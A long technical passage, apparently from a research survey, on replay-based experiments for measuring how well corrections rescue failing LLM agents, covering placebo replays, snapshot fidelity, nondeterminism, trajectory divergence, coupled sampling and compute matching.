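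A placebo replay measures this recovery. It restores the same step, executes the original action again and lets the agent continue from there. Canale and Soulis define the score of a correction as

score = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action,

with k = 5 continuations for each rate. If the refund agent succeeds in four of five continuations after opening the new policy and in one of five after repeating the faulty search, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

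Five continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 50 per cent in both arms, the standard error of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/5 + 0.5 × 0.5/5) ≈ 0.32,

or 32 points. Averaging over 100 cases reduces this to about 3 points, so the method suits questions about many runs better than verdicts on one.

The baseline can also let the agent choose again at step 12. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that resamples a step and measures how the spread of outcomes changes. A refund agent that chooses again might open the new policy unprompted. Comparing a correction with this baseline shows whether it works better than another try at the same step. Comparing it with a baseline that repeats the original action shows how much replacing that action helps.

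Some corrections may help simply by getting the agent to stop repeating an unproductive approach. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes a test for this with programming agents. From one saved state, the agent continues with no change, with more randomness in its choices, or with a note diagnosing the problem. If extra randomness helps as much as the note, the diagnosis has added little.

### Failures that disappear without a correction

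Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) show in *MASIF* how much the placebo matters. They studied local errors that do not decide the outcome alone, such as a failed tool call or a wrong inference, in teams of agents. For each of seven combinations of system and task set, they took 50 failed and 50 successful runs. They restored each run at its errors and continued it twice, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

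| System and task set | Successes that survive an unchanged replay | Failures rescued by an unchanged replay | Failures rescued by a correction | Difference in rescues, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 98.0% | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, MMLU | 100.0% | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 96.3% | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
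| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 82.0% | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 89.3% | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 36.7% | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 40.2% | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

On GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems, corrected replays rescued about half of the failures. Unchanged replays, which serve as the placebo, rescued 42.1 per cent, and the 7.3-point difference could be due to chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, unchanged replays of the same system rescued almost nothing, so nearly all of the recovery came from the correction. An experimenter therefore cannot use a placebo rate measured on a different set of tasks.

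Successful runs can also fail when replayed unchanged. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and files, only 36.7 per cent of successful runs succeeded again without a correction, and slightly more (40.4 per cent) did with one. An experimenter who replayed the runs only with corrections would see most of them fail and might blame the corrections.

Another possible explanation for the four large gains is that Gemini, which wrote the corrections, is better at these questions than the models that produced the original runs, including Qwen3.6-27B. If so, replacing any step with Gemini's work might help, whether or not the step contained an error. Having Gemini rewrite error-free steps as well would test this.

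### What SymTrace found about repairs

Luan and colleagues ran three agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. For each failure, human annotators marked the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error. In the first experiment, the same failure returned in 67.97 per cent of complete reruns and in 80.78 per cent of replays that restored the run up to the marked step. It returned in all three attempts for 41.42 per cent of cases with reruns and 52.43 per cent with replay.

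Every restored prefix matched its record exactly, so the other 19 per cent must come from later variation or from mistakes by the model that judged whether two failures were the same. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error. Of the 536 replays, 381 reused only two or three recorded events, so they held little fixed. Replay's advantage over a rerun was 9.8 points in that group and 25.7 points where it could reuse at least nine events.

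Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Because outcomes vary this much, one successful rerun is weak evidence of a repair. In one task, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. In a complete rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success even though the agents still had not found the data.

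The second experiment compared ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | What it receives from the failed run | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun | Only that it may have failed | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection | The final answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Critic | The final answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Random step | The prefix and a general request to re-check | 1 | 3.73% |
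| Last step | The prefix and a general request to re-check | 1 | 1.31% |
| Targeted step | The prefix, the symptoms found and the evidence for them | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method checks each step as the agents complete it. Fixed rules flag four symptoms: breaking a task constraint, repeating work without progress, continuing despite an unresolved error, and making claims the results contradict. A model then confirms or rejects these findings. At the first sufficiently suspicious step, SymTrace restores the prefix and adds a note with the symptoms and the evidence.

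The random-step and last-step controls show that a restored prefix and a second chance are not enough to repair 20.15 per cent of failures. They do not show whether the choice of step or the content of the note made the difference, because the targeted method changed both, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Sending the general request to the targeted step would separate the two. Neither control is a placebo replay, since both included a request for the agents to find and correct a problem. The first experiment doesn't provide the missing placebo comparison, because it measured how often the same failure returned, not how often the task succeeded.

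The comparison with self-reflection and the critic isolates the effect of timing even less well. Those two methods were given the failed answer but none of the steps behind it, while the targeted method used evidence from the trace. The targeted method's advantage could come from better evidence, from keeping the early work, or from intervening partway through. To separate these, an experimenter could give the critic the same symptoms and evidence before it starts its complete rerun.

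Even with a single attempt, the targeted method used more API calls (requests to the model's server) than the complete reruns. The recorded calls add up to 1,328 for the targeted method and 1,021 for the reruns, but the targeted method still repaired more failures per call. Luan and colleagues tested the repair methods only on failures, so their results include a correction rate but not the corruption rate needed to find the break-even point.

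### Repeating the original action

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured how much replay scores vary when nothing about the experiment changes. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked on simulated household tasks. Zhang restored 172 points in its runs and continued from each one after the original action and after four alternatives. Each action had 16 continuations, and Zhang then repeated the whole measurement with new random seeds, which makes

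172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

The score at each point was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Although the recorded run had failed, Zhang ran the original action again instead of counting it as a failure, following the same logic as the placebo replay.

An earlier measurement with only three continuations per action gave a score of exactly zero at 105 of the 172 points. Three continuations can easily miss a real effect, so these zeros don't show that the agent's choice made no difference. If the original action always fails and each alternative succeeds 10 per cent of the time, all 12 continuations of the alternatives will still fail about 28 per cent of the time, giving a score of zero. With 16 continuations, 31 of the 105 scores moved away from zero, though none by enough to rule out chance. Across all 172 points,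 only three scores in the second set of continuations were clearly different from zero.

Zhang also tried to repair 30 failed runs. In one version, Zhang went back to the point where the model had been least confident and chose the alternative that had succeeded most often in the first set of continuations, then used the second set to measure how well that choice worked. Using separate sets matters because the alternative that scores best out of four does so partly by luck, so its success rate would tend to fall on a fresh test.

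At low-confidence steps, the chosen alternatives succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than the original actions, with an interval of 0.6 to 20.6. They succeeded 3.33 percentage points more often than alternatives chosen the same way at random steps, with an interval of −2.1 to 13.3. Changing the action helped, but the experiment could not show that low confidence was a good guide to where to intervene. Reporting only the first comparison could easily make it seem that the experiment had shown both.

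### Side effects that the record cannot restore

Replaying recorded results restores what the agent has seen, but it doesn't restore the changes the agent made to its environment. If a replay stops at step 30 of the refund case, the agent has read that several refunds went through, but the restarted shop has issued none. When the agent checks the accounts, it finds a contradiction that did not exist in the original run. Luan and colleagues warn about this problem, but they kept all 536 failures in their evaluation whether or not the runs depended on such changes. Of their 200 tasks, 70 required the agents to change something on a website.

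One remedy is to re-execute the recorded actions in a simulated environment. Canale and Soulis do this and check that every observation matches the record byte for byte before they intervene. Another is to save the environment together with the conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both and takes the earlier model outputs and tool results from its log.

Repeating the recorded actions works only if the environment responds as it did before. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can diverge from the recording when a window opens late. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retries such replays up to three times.

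### State that a snapshot leaves out

A saved state can look complete and still lack something that affects later steps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. A fixed program replaced the agent so that a model could not add variation. The snapshots were identical by every check, and the five copies restored from each one agreed in all 24 cases. Yet the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

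The snapshots had left out the random-number generator's position in its sequence. The copies all restarted at the same wrong position, so they all had the same tool failures, but not those of the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every difference disappeared. The final grade was the same in every condition because the program retried each failed tool until it worked. Comparing only final grades would therefore have hidden the fault, though the experiment does not show whether the fault would change a model's behaviour.

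Differences in login state can cause similar problems. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt one run in a set of simulated apps in two ways. Both versions matched the recorded outputs, database changes and verdict. But when they ran the same extra program in each, it created a playlist in one and was refused in the other. The service kept its list of cancelled login tokens outside the database, so the database comparison could not reveal the difference.

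### Why temperature zero is not enough

Identical requests to a hosted model can produce different answers even when the temperature is set to zero, so this setting does not remove all chance from an experiment. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition for each request. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice may affect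 everything it writes afterwards.

Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. The varying answers had agreed for their first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on the test, but an agent can write more than that in a single step.

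These differences affect whole evaluations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that a programming agent's success rate ranged from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent across ten identical evaluations, even at temperature zero. That setting also made the agent much weaker, with an average success rate of 20.4 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent at temperature 1.

Returning recorded outputs avoids this problem in the prefix, because the replay does not call the model before step t. After step t, the experimenter must either repeat the continuation and average the results, or run the model on a server that makes its calculations repeatable.

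### Checking that a replay is faithful

The first check compares the rebuilt prefix with the record. *ControlScope*, for example, compares the recorded tool names, arguments, observations and final files with those from the replay, after adjusting for harmless differences in file timestamps. The check itself also needs testing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 small changes to saved states, and their check caught all of them, but such a test cannot reveal state that the snapshot never included.

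In the second check, experimenters leave the history unchanged and compare the restored run's continuation with the original's. Comparing restored copies with one another is not enough, since they can share a fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that experimenters set a minimum agreement rate in advance, then measure and publish how often the two continuations agree. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed included this step.

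Exact agreement is a reasonable standard for a fixed program, but often not for a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, none of four repeated calls gave the same output, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34. For hosted models, they suggest requiring the results of many restored and original continuations to agree within a margin.

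A check that a replay matches the original run can be too strict as well as too lenient. Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed runs by executing their recorded code again, and rejected 29 because something differed. In 25 of the 29, the first difference was in text that varied with a login token's expiry time, but 24 of those 25 still ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original. Experimenters can't simply ignore such text, though, because a live agent might react to it.

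Discarding every run that fails a check can also distort the sample. Only 1 of the 30 runs with repeated logins passed Liu and Lu's strict check under the original settings, compared with all 41 others. An experiment limited to the runs that passed would have excluded nearly all of the longer tasks and every task that used several apps. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number that passed from 42 to 68 of 71, so better restoration can recover many of these runs.

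### The smallest effect worth reporting

Unchanged replays also help establish the smallest effect that an experiment can detect. An experimenter can run two separate batches of them on the same cases and compare their success rates. Any difference is noise, because neither batch contains a correction. An effect no larger than the usual differences between such batches should not count as a finding.

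In Zhang's repeated measurement, scores for the same point in a transcript differed by 5.6 points on average between the two sets of 16 continuations. When the first set contained only one continuation per action, the average difference from the full second set was 13.6 points. Averaging over many cases makes smaller effects detectable. This is how Huang, Narechania and Sinha could detect a 23-point gain on OlympiadBench with 50 failed runs, though not the 7.3-point gain on GSMPlus.

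This limit covers only random variation. If a snapshot leaves something out, both batches of placebo replays will start from the same wrong state and may agree perfectly. Comparing a correction with its placebo is still fair if both start from the same restored copy, but the result applies to a slightly different run from the one on record.

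## How trajectories diverge after a correction, and what replay can no longer show

Replay can give two correctors the same information only up to the first correction. Once the agent acts on that correction, its run begins to differ from the recorded one. This growing difference is called trajectory divergence.

Suppose a live corrector can write several notes on the refund case. At step 12 it points out the new policy, and the agent pays the right amount from step 20. At step 25 the corrector sees correct refunds and may write about something else, such as a misread delivery date. In the held-back feedback arm, the agent has not received the first note and is still paying €20 per order at step 25, so the same corrector would write about the wrong refunds.

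The experimenter then has no good way to match the second note. Copying it from the live arm keeps the words the same, but the note may describe events that never happened in the other run. If the corrector writes a new note instead, the advice fits, but the two arms now differ in information and feedback as well as timing. Notes stored from the original failed run can also describe events that don't happen in a corrected run. For example, the note "The refund at step 20 was twice the right amount" is false once the agent has read the new policy.

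When experimenters restore a run and let the agent continue live, the resulting success rates remain valid even though the trajectories diverge. Each continuation runs to its own ending, so comparing corrected continuations with placebo replays still measures the effect of one correction. Divergence causes problems when experimenters rely on recorded steps or stored feedback from after the point of correction.

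### How quickly two runs separate

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) changed a single action by a web agent. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose from a list of actions on live websites. They removed its first choice from the list, ran the agent again and compared the two runs.

| Step after the change | Both runs choose the same action | Overlap between their pages |
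|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the number of different words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either, so identical pages score 1. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs were in entirely different parts of the website after one step. That may be too strong, since the pages still shared half their words. But most of the next actions differed, so a note about the original run's next action would usually not have applied.

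The action the experimenters removed was valid, so the change was not a correction. In 38 per cent of cases the agent then invented an action that the page did not offer. The comparison also lacks a placebo rerun with nothing changed, so some of the difference might have appeared anyway.

Much smaller disagreements add up over a long run. If two runs that have matched so far choose differently 2 per cent of the time at each step, the chance that they are still identical after n steps is 0.98ⁿ. For the 28 steps that follow step 12 of the refund case, this is 57 per cent. After 60 steps it is

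0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30,

or about 30 per cent. The calculation assumes a constant rate of disagreement and counts only identical paths, although two runs can take different paths to the same result.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how much more runs diverge when the model is switched partway through than when it stays the same. The experiment used software-repair agents with a smaller model (Qwen3-4B) and a larger one (Qwen3-14B). Gonuguntla restored each run at 30 and 70 per cent of its length, then continued one copy with the same model and a second copy with the other. The same-model copies serve as placebo replays.

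In the table, "still valid" means the share of the remaining recorded actions that come before the first difference. Edit distance is roughly the fraction of actions that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one continuation into the other.

| Change of model | Restored at | Still valid, same model | Still valid, other model | Edit distance, same model | Edit distance, other model |
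|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Smaller to larger | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Larger to smaller | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Larger to smaller | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The smaller model's runs diverged heavily even without a change, mainly because its server did not reproduce its outputs reliably. The larger model's runs are easier to interpret. When the same model continued from the early point, 73.8 per cent of the record remained valid, compared with 8.0 per cent after a switch.

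Later changes caused less divergence, partly because fewer steps were left, but also because the runs took longer to diverge. When the larger model took over, the first difference came on average 0.6 actions after an early switch and 3.6 after a late one. If corrections behave similarly, the record will be least useful after early corrections, which are the most important ones to study in a timing experiment. Corrections may cause less divergence, though, because a note adds one message while a new model makes every later decision.

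Gonuguntla also tested whether recorded runs could predict the result of switching models. For each task, the prediction was the result the replacement model had achieved when working alone. These predictions were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three switches that led to success and predicted two successes that did not happen. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that predictions can be right almost every time and still miss every success.

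Measured divergence also depends on what the experimenter compares. Comparing tokens exaggerates it, because two runs can word a thought differently and then take the same action. In one case from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, unmodified runs of a programming agent had typically diverged by the fifth token. Looking only at actions, however, can understate the divergence. *AgentDiff* (2026) reports 1,800 runs in which experimenters reworded the agent's task. When the rewording affected the meaning, the agent's first action tended to stay the same, but its reasoning drifted from the original starting at the second step.

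### Why an irrelevant early step can look important

Divergence also makes it harder to find the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* measures a step's effect by having the agent choose again at that step, but the agent then also chooses again at every later step.

If the refund agent starts again from step 3, where it looks up an order, it also gets another chance to find the right policy at step 12. Some of the new runs will succeed, which will make the order lookup seem to have caused the failure. The size of an effect therefore doesn't show which step was responsible.

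*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this through a point-of-commitment rule. This rule attributes the outcome to the latest step at which choosing again still changes it detectably (the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero). After that step, the outcome is settled. In a three-step simulation designed so that the middle step was decisive, the rule picked that step.

The rule finds the last chance to avoid a failure, which may come well after the mistake. The refund agent opens the old policy at step 12 but could still look for a newer one at step 15 or 19, so the rule might pick one of those steps instead. The choice can also depend on the number of replays, because running more of them can make a small effect at a later step detectable, and the rule then picks that step.

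### Three effects in a four-step chain

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses a four-step chain to show that "the effect of a step" can mean several things. It can be retold as a very simple refund case:

1. The agent picks one of two greetings at random. This affects nothing else.
2. It opens the new policy or the old one, with equal probability.
3. It picks one of two formats for its notes at random. This also affects nothing else.
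4. It pays the rate in the policy it opened with probability 0.9, and the other rate with probability 0.1.

The agent scores half a point for opening the new policy and half a point for paying the new rate. In the recorded run it did both, so it scored 1. The experimenter redraws one step at a time, letting the agent choose again with the same probabilities, and records the average change in score.

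| Step redrawn | Later steps use fresh randomness | Later steps reuse the recorded randomness | Later steps pinned to the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Note format | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing the greeting makes the agent choose a policy again. It gets the policy right half the time and the payment right half the time, so its average score falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the policy itself has the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal for every possible recorded run of this chain, so more replays cannot show that the policy step is decisive and the greeting is irrelevant.

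With shared randomness, every later step reuses its random draw from the recorded run, so a new greeting has exactly zero effect. Redrawing the policy still affects the score. The recorded payment draw makes the agent follow the policy it opens, so if it now opens the old policy, it pays the old rate and scores 0. This happens half the time, so the average is again 0.5.

Pinning keeps every later action unchanged. If the agent opens the old policy but the experimenter forces it to pay the new rate, the agent scores 0.5. The average score over both policies is 0.75, which gives a direct effect of −0.25. The other −0.25 of the policy's effect comes through the payment.

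The pinned result depends on unusual behaviour, because an agent that opens the old policy would pay the new rate only 10 per cent of the time. Experimenters do something similar when they correct a step and assume that the recorded later steps would still have followed. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the pinned actions are in the cases where the redrawn step changed. An average over all cases hides the problem, since it is 50 per cent however closely the agent follows its policy.

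A step can affect the score even when its measured effect under shared randomness is exactly zero. In one run in ten, the payment draw makes the agent go against the policy it opened. Suppose it opened the new policy but paid the old rate, for a score of 0.5. If it opens the old policy with the same payment draw, it pays the new rate and scores 0.5 again. The measured effect is zero because the choice of policy changed both halves of the score and the two changes cancelled out. Holding the payment fixed gives a direct effect of −0.25.

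The cancellation is exact only because the two halves of the score have equal weight. When Mahale tried five other weightings in simulation, the exact zeros disappeared. Partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor.

A zero can also mean that redrawing never changed the action. If the refund agent always opens the first search result, redrawing step 12 produces the same faulty search every time, even though replacing that search would fix the case. Experimenters should therefore report how often the redrawn action differed from the original.

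The point-of-commitment rule and shared randomness also pick different steps. In 60 simulated runs of the chain, the rule always chose the payment, while under shared randomness the policy had the largest effect in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable and shared randomness identifies whose action made the difference. These results come from a constructed chain, and Mahale has not tested the method on a working agent.

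Comparing a correction with a placebo replay distinguishes irrelevant steps from decisive ones without any shared randomness, because the later steps vary in both. In the chain, keeping the greeting and redrawing everything after it gives an average of 0.5, the same as choosing a new greeting, so the difference is zero. Keeping the policy and redrawing the later steps gives an average of 0.95, compared with 0.5 when the policy is redrawn too. The drawback is that both averages are noisy.

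### Sharing the random draws

Coupled sampling can reduce that noise. The experimenter uses the same random draws in both branches, so good or bad luck tends to affect them equally. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used it to compare models on the same questions. Each model still gives every answer with its usual probability, so the average difference in their scores is unchanged, but its variance becomes

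Var(coupled) = Var(separate) − 2 × Cov(score of A, score of B).

If the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the covariance is positive and the comparison needs fewer samples. In the experiments, it needed up to 75 per cent fewer. The mathematical guarantee covers only simple cases with one-token answers, and one of these also requires the models to be sufficiently similar.

Two branches of a corrected run use the same model but give it different contexts, which limits how often shared draws can produce the same choice. If p and q are the probabilities that the two branches assign to each option, the total variation distance between them is

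TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Suppose the refund agent opens the old policy with probability 0.7 and the new one with probability 0.3, and a note changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. The total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. No method of sharing randomness can make the branches agree more often than 1 − TV, which is 50 per cent here. A method that reaches this limit is called a maximal coupling.

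Reusing the same random numbers can produce far less agreement than maximal coupling. A common kind of sampler lays the possible tokens along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. If the first token's probability changes, all the others shift along the line, and the same number may land on a different token. In Mahale's calculations with artificial distributions at a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling produced agreement 82 per cent of the time. Reusing the number produced agreement from 63 per cent to less than 1 per cent of the time, depending on the number of tokens and how their probabilities were spread. Unlike reusing the number, maximal coupling needs the probabilities from both branches at every token.

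Even with maximal coupling, two branches are less likely to stay identical over a long run. If the distance between their output distributions is only 0.02 at each of 60 steps, coupling the steps one at a time leaves about a 30 per cent chance of an identical path. After the first different choice, the contexts have less in common, so the distance usually grows and the shared random draws do less to keep the branches together.

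Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, observed a similar decline with language models. They coupled whole answers from a model before and after further training, and skipped the scoring whenever the two versions gave the same answer. They could skip 60 to 80 per cent of the scores after 10 training steps, 14 to 23 per cent after 50, and 6 to 7 per cent after 250. Here the models changed rather than the contexts, but the same limit applies to both.

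If nobody saved the original random draws, an experimenter can sometimes infer them. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe sampling as adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Given a finished text, they work out noise that would have produced it, then reuse that noise after changing the model.

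How one particular text would have turned out after a change depends on the assumed sampling method, since two samplers can give every token the same probability and still imply different outcomes in a given case. The claim "this refund run would have succeeded with the note" therefore rests on an assumption that data cannot fully test, though the note's average effect across runs can be estimated without it.

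Reused noise can also keep a new text too close to the old one. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) reused noise when rewriting students' summaries to reach a different score. Before they trained the model further, this raised similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is identical. After they trained the model to imitate student writing, similarity reached 0.80, but the rewrites no longer matched their target scores at all. More training on the target scores fixed this and lowered similarity to 0.39.

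Their method stores noise by position in the text, so if a correction adds a step to an agent's trajectory, the noise that belonged to one decision may be applied to another.

### Importance weighting and DAgger

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced this problem long before language-model agents. They often want to know how well a new policy, or way of choosing actions, would perform when they only have runs recorded under an old one. Importance weighting counts each recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The weight is a product over all the steps:

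w = ∏ (probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

If the new policy would take a recorded action with probability 0.9 and the old one took it with probability 0.6, that step multiplies the run's weight by 1.5.

Over a long run, these products become so unequal that a few runs dominate the result. Suppose an agent has two options at every step and chooses each half the time, but would choose them 65 and 35 per cent of the time with a corrector. The effective number of runs is roughly the actual number divided by the average of w². That average grows at each step by a factor of

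0.65²/0.5 + 0.35²/0.5 = 1.09.

After 28 steps, 1,000 recorded runs are worth about 90, and after 60 steps about 6.

Gonuguntla points out a second obstacle for language-model agents. Their actions are free text, so the old policy may give almost no probability to what the new one would write. Weighting also cannot supply events missing from the record. If an uncorrected refund agent never opens the new refund policy document, no weighting of its runs can show what it would do after reading it. Gonuguntla suggests using live branches to check any method that estimates such results from recorded runs.

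A related problem occurs when a program learns by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, it may make up to T²ε mistakes, because one mistake can take it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 40 steps, that limit is 16 mistakes, compared with 0.4 expected if mistakes did not lead to others.

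Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts on its own, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels so far. After several rounds, the limit on the extra cost falls to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as T when a mistake ruins everything that follows, and the advantage then disappears.

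Feedback stored from a recorded run, like a demonstration, may cover situations that the corrected agent never reaches. DAgger suggests asking the corrector again in the situations the agent does reach. It also suggests that divergence will matter less in a simulated shop, where the agent can cancel a wrong refund, than in a real one where it cannot.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to make one change per run and let everything after it happen live. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returns. The agent replays its recorded steps up to that point, then continues without the document. Repeating this for every document in every search shows which documents mattered. For a basic timing experiment, one note per run is usually enough.

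This design cannot show how corrections work together. Suppose the refund agent has opened the old policy and also misread a delivery date, and either mistake alone makes the case fail. Correcting only one never produces a success, so each correction looks worthless, although the two together would fix the case. The design also leaves out an advantage of live correction, where the corrector can check whether its first note worked and follow up.

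Anything else that stays recorded further limits what replay can show. In a second version of their "Acknowledged" test, Li and colleagues replaced only one of a model's earlier replies at a time, and the model then wrote its later replies again in response to the recorded user messages. In 63.7 per cent of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement raised the final score. Li and colleagues tested about six replies per conversation, so some of these gains may be due to chance. The simulated user also could not react to the new replies, and they state that their results exclude any such adaptation.

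An experimenter can let the correctors work normally but compare only their first decisions, made while their information still matches. The measure might be whether each corrector spotted the old policy, or whether the agent's next action was right. This does not measure the final outcome, and the case may still fail after a good first note. Both correctors must also decide at the same step, or the later one will have seen more.

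The experimenter can call the corrector again during each new run instead of delivering stored notes. Its advice then fits what the agent has done, and it can follow up on its earlier corrections. But the experiment then matches the corrector's policy across arms rather than its notes, so a difference between the arms could arise because one received better-informed notes. The extra calls also use more compute, and the corrector's randomness adds noise.

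A short test, which stops a few steps after the correction, gives the runs less time to diverge. If two runs have a 2 per cent chance of disagreeing at each step, they have a 90 per cent chance of still matching after five steps. In the refund case, however, the first payment comes eight steps after the mistake, so a five-step test would end before any money moved. The experimenter would need to measure something earlier, such as whether the agent has opened the new policy. Short tests can also overstate the value of a correction, because an agent that would have found its own mistake a few steps later is counted as having needed help.

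A divergence curve shows the share of runs that still match the record at each step after the correction. The experimenter should draw one curve for corrected runs and one for placebo replays, and say whether a match means the same action, the same state of the environment or both. The gap between the curves shows how much divergence the correction caused. In Gonuguntla's early switches from the larger model to the smaller one, for example, 97.8 per cent of the runs diverged at some point, compared with 53.3 per cent of the placebo replays.

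The curve shows how long stored information remained usable, though it requires extra placebo runs and does not remove any divergence. If only 10 per cent of corrected refund runs still match the record at step 25, a note stored from that step will be reliable in few of them.

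## Matching the compute spent on correction

Because extra compute can pass for a timing effect, live and late correctors need equal budgets. Experimenters first have to decide what to count.

### Six ways to count the cost

| Unit | What it leaves out | Which corrector it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Everything the corrector reads | A live one that reads a lot and writes short verdicts |
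| Input tokens | How long the corrector reasons | A late one that reads the run once and reasons at length |
| Calls to the model | The length of each call | A late one that does all its work in one long call |
| Environment steps | Reading and reasoning between the agent's actions | A live one, because late repairs need extra steps |
| Elapsed time | How much work runs in parallel | A late one whose reviews can run side by side |
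| Money | Anything the provider doesn't charge for | Depends on the price list |

Which of two methods uses less compute can depend on whether compute is measured in tokens or in time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared two ways of spending more computation on competition mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model either wrote one longer solution or wrote many solutions at once and kept the most common answer. The single solution reached about 83 per cent accuracy with roughly a ninth of the tokens, but the many solutions reached that accuracy 1.6 times faster. A chip working on one answer spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, so 16 answers together take hardly longer than one.

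Counting arithmetic operations can also reverse a comparison between methods. The method in Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, has a model revise a solution until a revision leaves the text unchanged, then start a fresh attempt. With equal arithmetic, it matched the accuracy of voting over independent attempts on three of five mathematics benchmarks. In a timing test on one of the three, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, while voting took 176.5. But under a fixed time limit, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the arithmetic.

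The number of attempts is an even cruder measure of compute. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent attempts beat a chain of revisions with the same number of solutions. The models also generated much less reasoning on later attempts in a chain, so the revisions used fewer tokens. Gu and colleagues attributed most of the gap to revisions staying too close to earlier answers.

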